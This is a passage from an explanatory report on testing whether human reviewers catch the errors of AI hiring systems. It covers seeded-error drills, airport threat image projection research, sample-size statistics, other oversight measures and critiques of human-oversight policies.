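Finally, reviewers need to see what they missed, preferably alongside the relevant line of the CV. Without this feedback, seeding measures their performance but does little to help them improve.

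### Forced errors in a test environment

The Spanish guide's "forced error" mode is a cautious form of seeding. AESIA wants the provider to build it and the deployer to use it before release and in training, with data and cases that resemble real use. In the insulin example, the system proposes an unsuitable dose based on abnormal blood values. The doctor has to spot the problem, mark the proposal as wrong and enter the right dose.

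AESIA would not allow this mode in live use, because a deliberate error could lead to a real one. That is clearly right for an insulin pump. But people in a test environment know they are being tested, have no backlog, and probably see far more faults than usual, so their results are likely to be better than on an ordinary working day.

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, is more open to testing during normal work. Its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) includes regular "red team" anomalies, provided they do not impair the operators' performance or affect individuals. The organisation records how accurately and quickly operators respond each time. The checklist is for self-assessment, not a formal test of compliance.

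A recruitment system can meet those conditions more easily than an insulin pump, because an invented applicant can pass through the queue without anyone acting on the result. An employer could use the forced error mode to train new reviewers, then add invented applicants to the live queue.

### False threats in airport scanners

Airports have used seeded errors to test security screeners for decades. In threat image projection, software inserts X-ray images of bombs, guns or knives into the scans of passengers' bags and records whether the screener notices. The US aviation authority was introducing it in 2000, according to Route Fifty's *Is that a gun or just a security test?* (2000), and it is now a regulated part of cabin baggage screening in the UK.

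The best evidence on whether this works comes from *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, by Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, who analysed almost 1.2 million projected threats shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. The software put a false threat in 2.9% of bags. When screeners pressed a button to report something suspicious, the software immediately told them whether the threat was false. If it was, they examined the bag again with the false threat removed.

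The researchers compared the screeners' scores with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners who were better at spotting projected threats were also better at spotting real ones. For each standard deviation increase in the projection score, a screener's odds of passing a covert test rose by nearly half.

The scores were less useful as absolute figures. Screeners caught 79% of the items in covert tests, a lower rate than for projected threats. Buser and colleagues caution against expecting someone who catches 90% of projected threats to catch 90% of real ones. Similarly, an HR department's hit rate on seeded errors is probably a good guide to whether detection is improving, but an overestimate of the share of real faults it catches.

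Hit rates on the projected images also rose over the four years, but the data couldn't show whether the screeners had become more skilled or had learned to recognise the images.

Seeding can also reveal problems with working conditions. CASRA (2018), a newsletter from a Swiss aviation security research centre, describes a study in which hit rates on projected threats began to fall after ten minutes when the workload was high. An employer could use seeded errors to decide when reviewers need a break.

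The comparison with airports has limits. A bag either contains a gun or it doesn't, while experts may disagree about whether an assessment is unfair. Screeners also check bags much faster than reviewers read CVs, so an airport collects results more quickly.

### How many seeded errors are enough

A hit rate from a handful of seeded errors means very little. If the true rate is p and the test uses n errors, the margin of error at 95% confidence is about:

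1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

At a hit rate of 60%, the provider needs 93 seeded errors to bring the margin of error down to ten percentage points, and 369 to bring it down to five. To have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement from 60% to 70% between two screens, the provider would need about 350 seeded errors for each screen.

The margin of error also affects the pass mark. If reviewers catch 56 of 93 errors, the true hit rate could plausibly be anywhere from 50% to 70%. To show with reasonable confidence that it is at least 60%, they would have to catch about 65 of the 93.

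A reviewer who catches every seeded error in a test may still miss others. If the true miss rate is m, the chance of no misses in n trials is (1 − m)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when m is roughly 3 ÷ n, which is the upper limit on the miss rate at 95% confidence. A reviewer who catches all of 30 seeded errors may miss up to 10% of such errors, and lowering that limit to 1% takes 300 trials without a miss.

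The formulas assume the results are independent and the seeds resemble real faults. Showing the same missing certificate to one reviewer 93 times would not produce independent results.

At the airport's rate of 2.9%, the three HR reviewers would get about six seeded errors a day between them, on top of their 200 real assessments. The team would reach 93 seeded errors in 16 working days, but each reviewer would need about 47 days to reach that number alone.

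Comparing individuals fairly takes even longer. Buser and colleagues recommend a reliability of at least 0.8 if scores have consequences for a screener, which means that at least 80% of the variation in scores reflects real differences between people. At the airport they studied, this required 159 to 324 projected threats per screener, depending on the period. An HR reviewer who sees two seeds a day would need roughly four to eight months to see that many, so an employer would do better to judge the interface and the team than individual reviewers.

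### Objections to seeding

Some reviewers will see seeded errors as a trick. The usual answer is to tell them that the queue contains tests, but not which items are tests. The airport's screeners knew about the monitoring, and their scores still predicted the results of covert tests. Agreeing beforehand with workers' representatives on who sees the results would also help. Some airports reward or penalise screeners for their scores, which would be hard to justify in an HR team where each person sees so few seeded errors.

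Six more reviews a day take only half an hour, but the team is already busy 93% of the time, so the average wait in the queueing model rises from 21 minutes to 34. The employer could seed only on quiet days, but would then learn nothing about busy days, when reviewers probably miss the most. It would be better to budget for the extra half-hour.

Reviewers may also learn to recognise the tests. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger note in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* that some projected threats look artificial. In a study cited by Buser and colleagues, screeners thought about a third of the images looked artificial. Invented applicants could have similar giveaways, such as CVs that all follow one template. The employer can retire seeds that everybody catches and add new ones regularly. The airport replaced at least 10% of its images every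 year.

Buser and colleagues warn that instant feedback may lead screeners to assume a bag is safe once the system indicates that it contains no projected threat. Similarly, a reviewer who doubts an assessment could drop the objection when told that the assessment isn't a test. The recruitment system should therefore reveal which assessments were seeded only after the reviewer has finished with them, perhaps at the end of the day.

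Seeding can also change the hit rate it is meant to measure, because people may catch more faults when faults are more common. Suppose a better recruitment system makes only 10 faulty assessments in 1,000, and the employer adds 30 seeds. Reviewers who check everything see four times as many faults as before. This may well keep them alert, which is one reason airports do it, but the measured hit rate applies only while the seeding continues. A one-month trial before an inspection would be weak evidence of how many faults reviewers catch during the rest of the year.

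### Other measures, and how to game them

Seeded errors test only for faults that someone has thought of, so an employer also needs other measures, though each of these can be gamed.

| Measure | What it can reveal | How to game it |
|---|---|---|
| Review time | Approvals too quick for anyone to have read the text | Leave the assessment open and do something else |
| Agreement between reviewers | Unclear criteria, or one reviewer who is out of step | Approve nearly everything |
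| Delayed re-review | Real faults that reviewers approved | Pick easy cases, or show the checker the first verdict |
| Stop drill | Whether the system halts safely, and whether staff dare to stop it | Announce the date in advance |

The table excludes the number of completed reviews because it is almost useless as a measure of quality. *Flow-by-Flow* observes that overloaded reviewers continue to approve and report throughput as before, so the organisation appears to be functioning well from the outside.

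High agreement between reviewers can be misleading. If two reviewers each approve 97% of assessments at random, they will agree about 94% of the time (0.97² + 0.03²). A statistic that corrects for chance, such as Cohen's kappa, would be about zero. Even agreement beyond chance may only mean that both reviewers miss the same errors.

Delayed re-review is probably the best complement to seeding, because it uses real faults. An expert who doesn't know the first decision checks a random sample of approved assessments some weeks later. In the running example, reviewers approve about 165 of the 200 assessments in the queue each day, including 11 faulty ones. Checking 10% of the approvals would take well over an hour a day and find about one fault a day. After a month, the employer could estimate how many faults the reviewers had missed and compare that with the number they had caught to get a hit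 rate without any seeds. This hit rate would be somewhat too high, since the expert will miss faults too.

An audit sample has to include rejected applicants. In its findings on recruitment, the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* describes hiring managers who assess successful candidates properly but rubber-stamp the rejection of those with low automated scores. An audit that looked only at people who got interviews would find only careful human review.

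Faults discovered later can also help show whether oversight works. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026), a proposal for tracking how AI companies automate their own research, recommends recording how severe each defect was, how long it took to discover and what kind of human review the output had received. An employer could do the same with faults revealed by complaints, but a low count could just mean that rejected applicants rarely learn why they were rejected.

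Pressing the stop button on a test copy shows only that the software works. A more demanding drill would put ten invented applicants into the live queue, all marked down for career breaks, to see whether anyone notices the pattern and stops the system. The employer can then check how long that took, whether any approved assessments still went out and whether the deadlines froze. It needs to plan for the interruption to real applications. The EDPS's checklist also asks for a formal guarantee that operators can halt the whole system without reprisals, which is especially important for junior HR officers.

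### Whether good test results would answer the critics

Some critics think the law is wrong to rely on human oversight. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 such policies and argues that people are mostly unable to do what the policies require, and that the policies still make flawed algorithms look acceptable. Agencies and vendors can then avoid accountability for the harm those algorithms cause, while the blame falls on the person who was supposed to catch the mistake.

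Before an agency adopts an algorithm, Green would require it to justify using one at all and to give empirical evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public would then review that justification, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval.

In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) compare the phrase "human in the loop" to greenwashing, because it makes a system sound safe without revealing what the person does. The loop metaphor comes from control engineering, where sensors send information to a controller, which sends instructions back to the machine. A hiring decision has no such return path. *Humanwashing* asks anyone who uses the phrase to say what effect the person has and what evidence there is for it.

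In a review of over a hundred studies, people and AI together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. Performance fell in decision tasks in particular, and when the AI was better than the people. This undermines the idea that adding a person always improves a system. Oversight may still be useful, though, because a team that is less accurate than the AI overall can stop some of the AI's worst mistakes.

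In a briefing on human oversight, the EDPS (2025) accepts that oversight is often a symbolic gesture and treats it as one safeguard among several. Drawing on work by Sterz and colleagues, it lists four conditions for effective oversight. Operators need the means to intervene, enough information to evaluate the output, the agency to override it, and intentions that fit their role.

These conditions help explain past failures. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which sent out automated welfare debt notices, many employees processed notices without proper review because management cared more about volume than accuracy. The Watson for Oncology system recommended unsafe cancer treatments, and many doctors lacked the time, tools or understanding to challenge it. On this view, an organisation can identify the missing condition, fix it and test the result. Under the EDPS's checklist, a system that needs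 frequent correction to avoid harm shouldn't go into production until the organisation has properly reduced the risks.

Both sides therefore want evidence that oversight works, and seeded errors could provide some of it. An opinion piece in The Parliament Magazine calls for similar evidence under the Act. It argues that the law wrongly assumes that oversight is effective, and that oversight needs to be tested in each high-risk application.

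Green wants the evidence before adoption, followed by a public decision on whether to go ahead. Article 14 requires the provider to design for effective oversight before sale, but doesn't expressly require an experiment or a vote. Some of the evidence can't be gathered before sale, because a provider can test its interface on volunteers but not on a customer's overworked HR department. A short supervised trial at the first few customers would supply some of what is missing. Green's plan is for government agencies, and it is unclear who would give democratic approval for a private employer's software.

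Even a good test result would not show whether the system should be in use at all. If the employer's criteria treat any career break as a weakness, a seeded test would count an assessment that ignores a break as faulty, and reviewers who caught every such assessment would get a perfect score for enforcing an unfair rule. Defenders of designed oversight would rely on other safeguards to deal with the rule, such as discrimination law and checks on the system itself, whereas Green would first put an agency's case for using such a system to public review.
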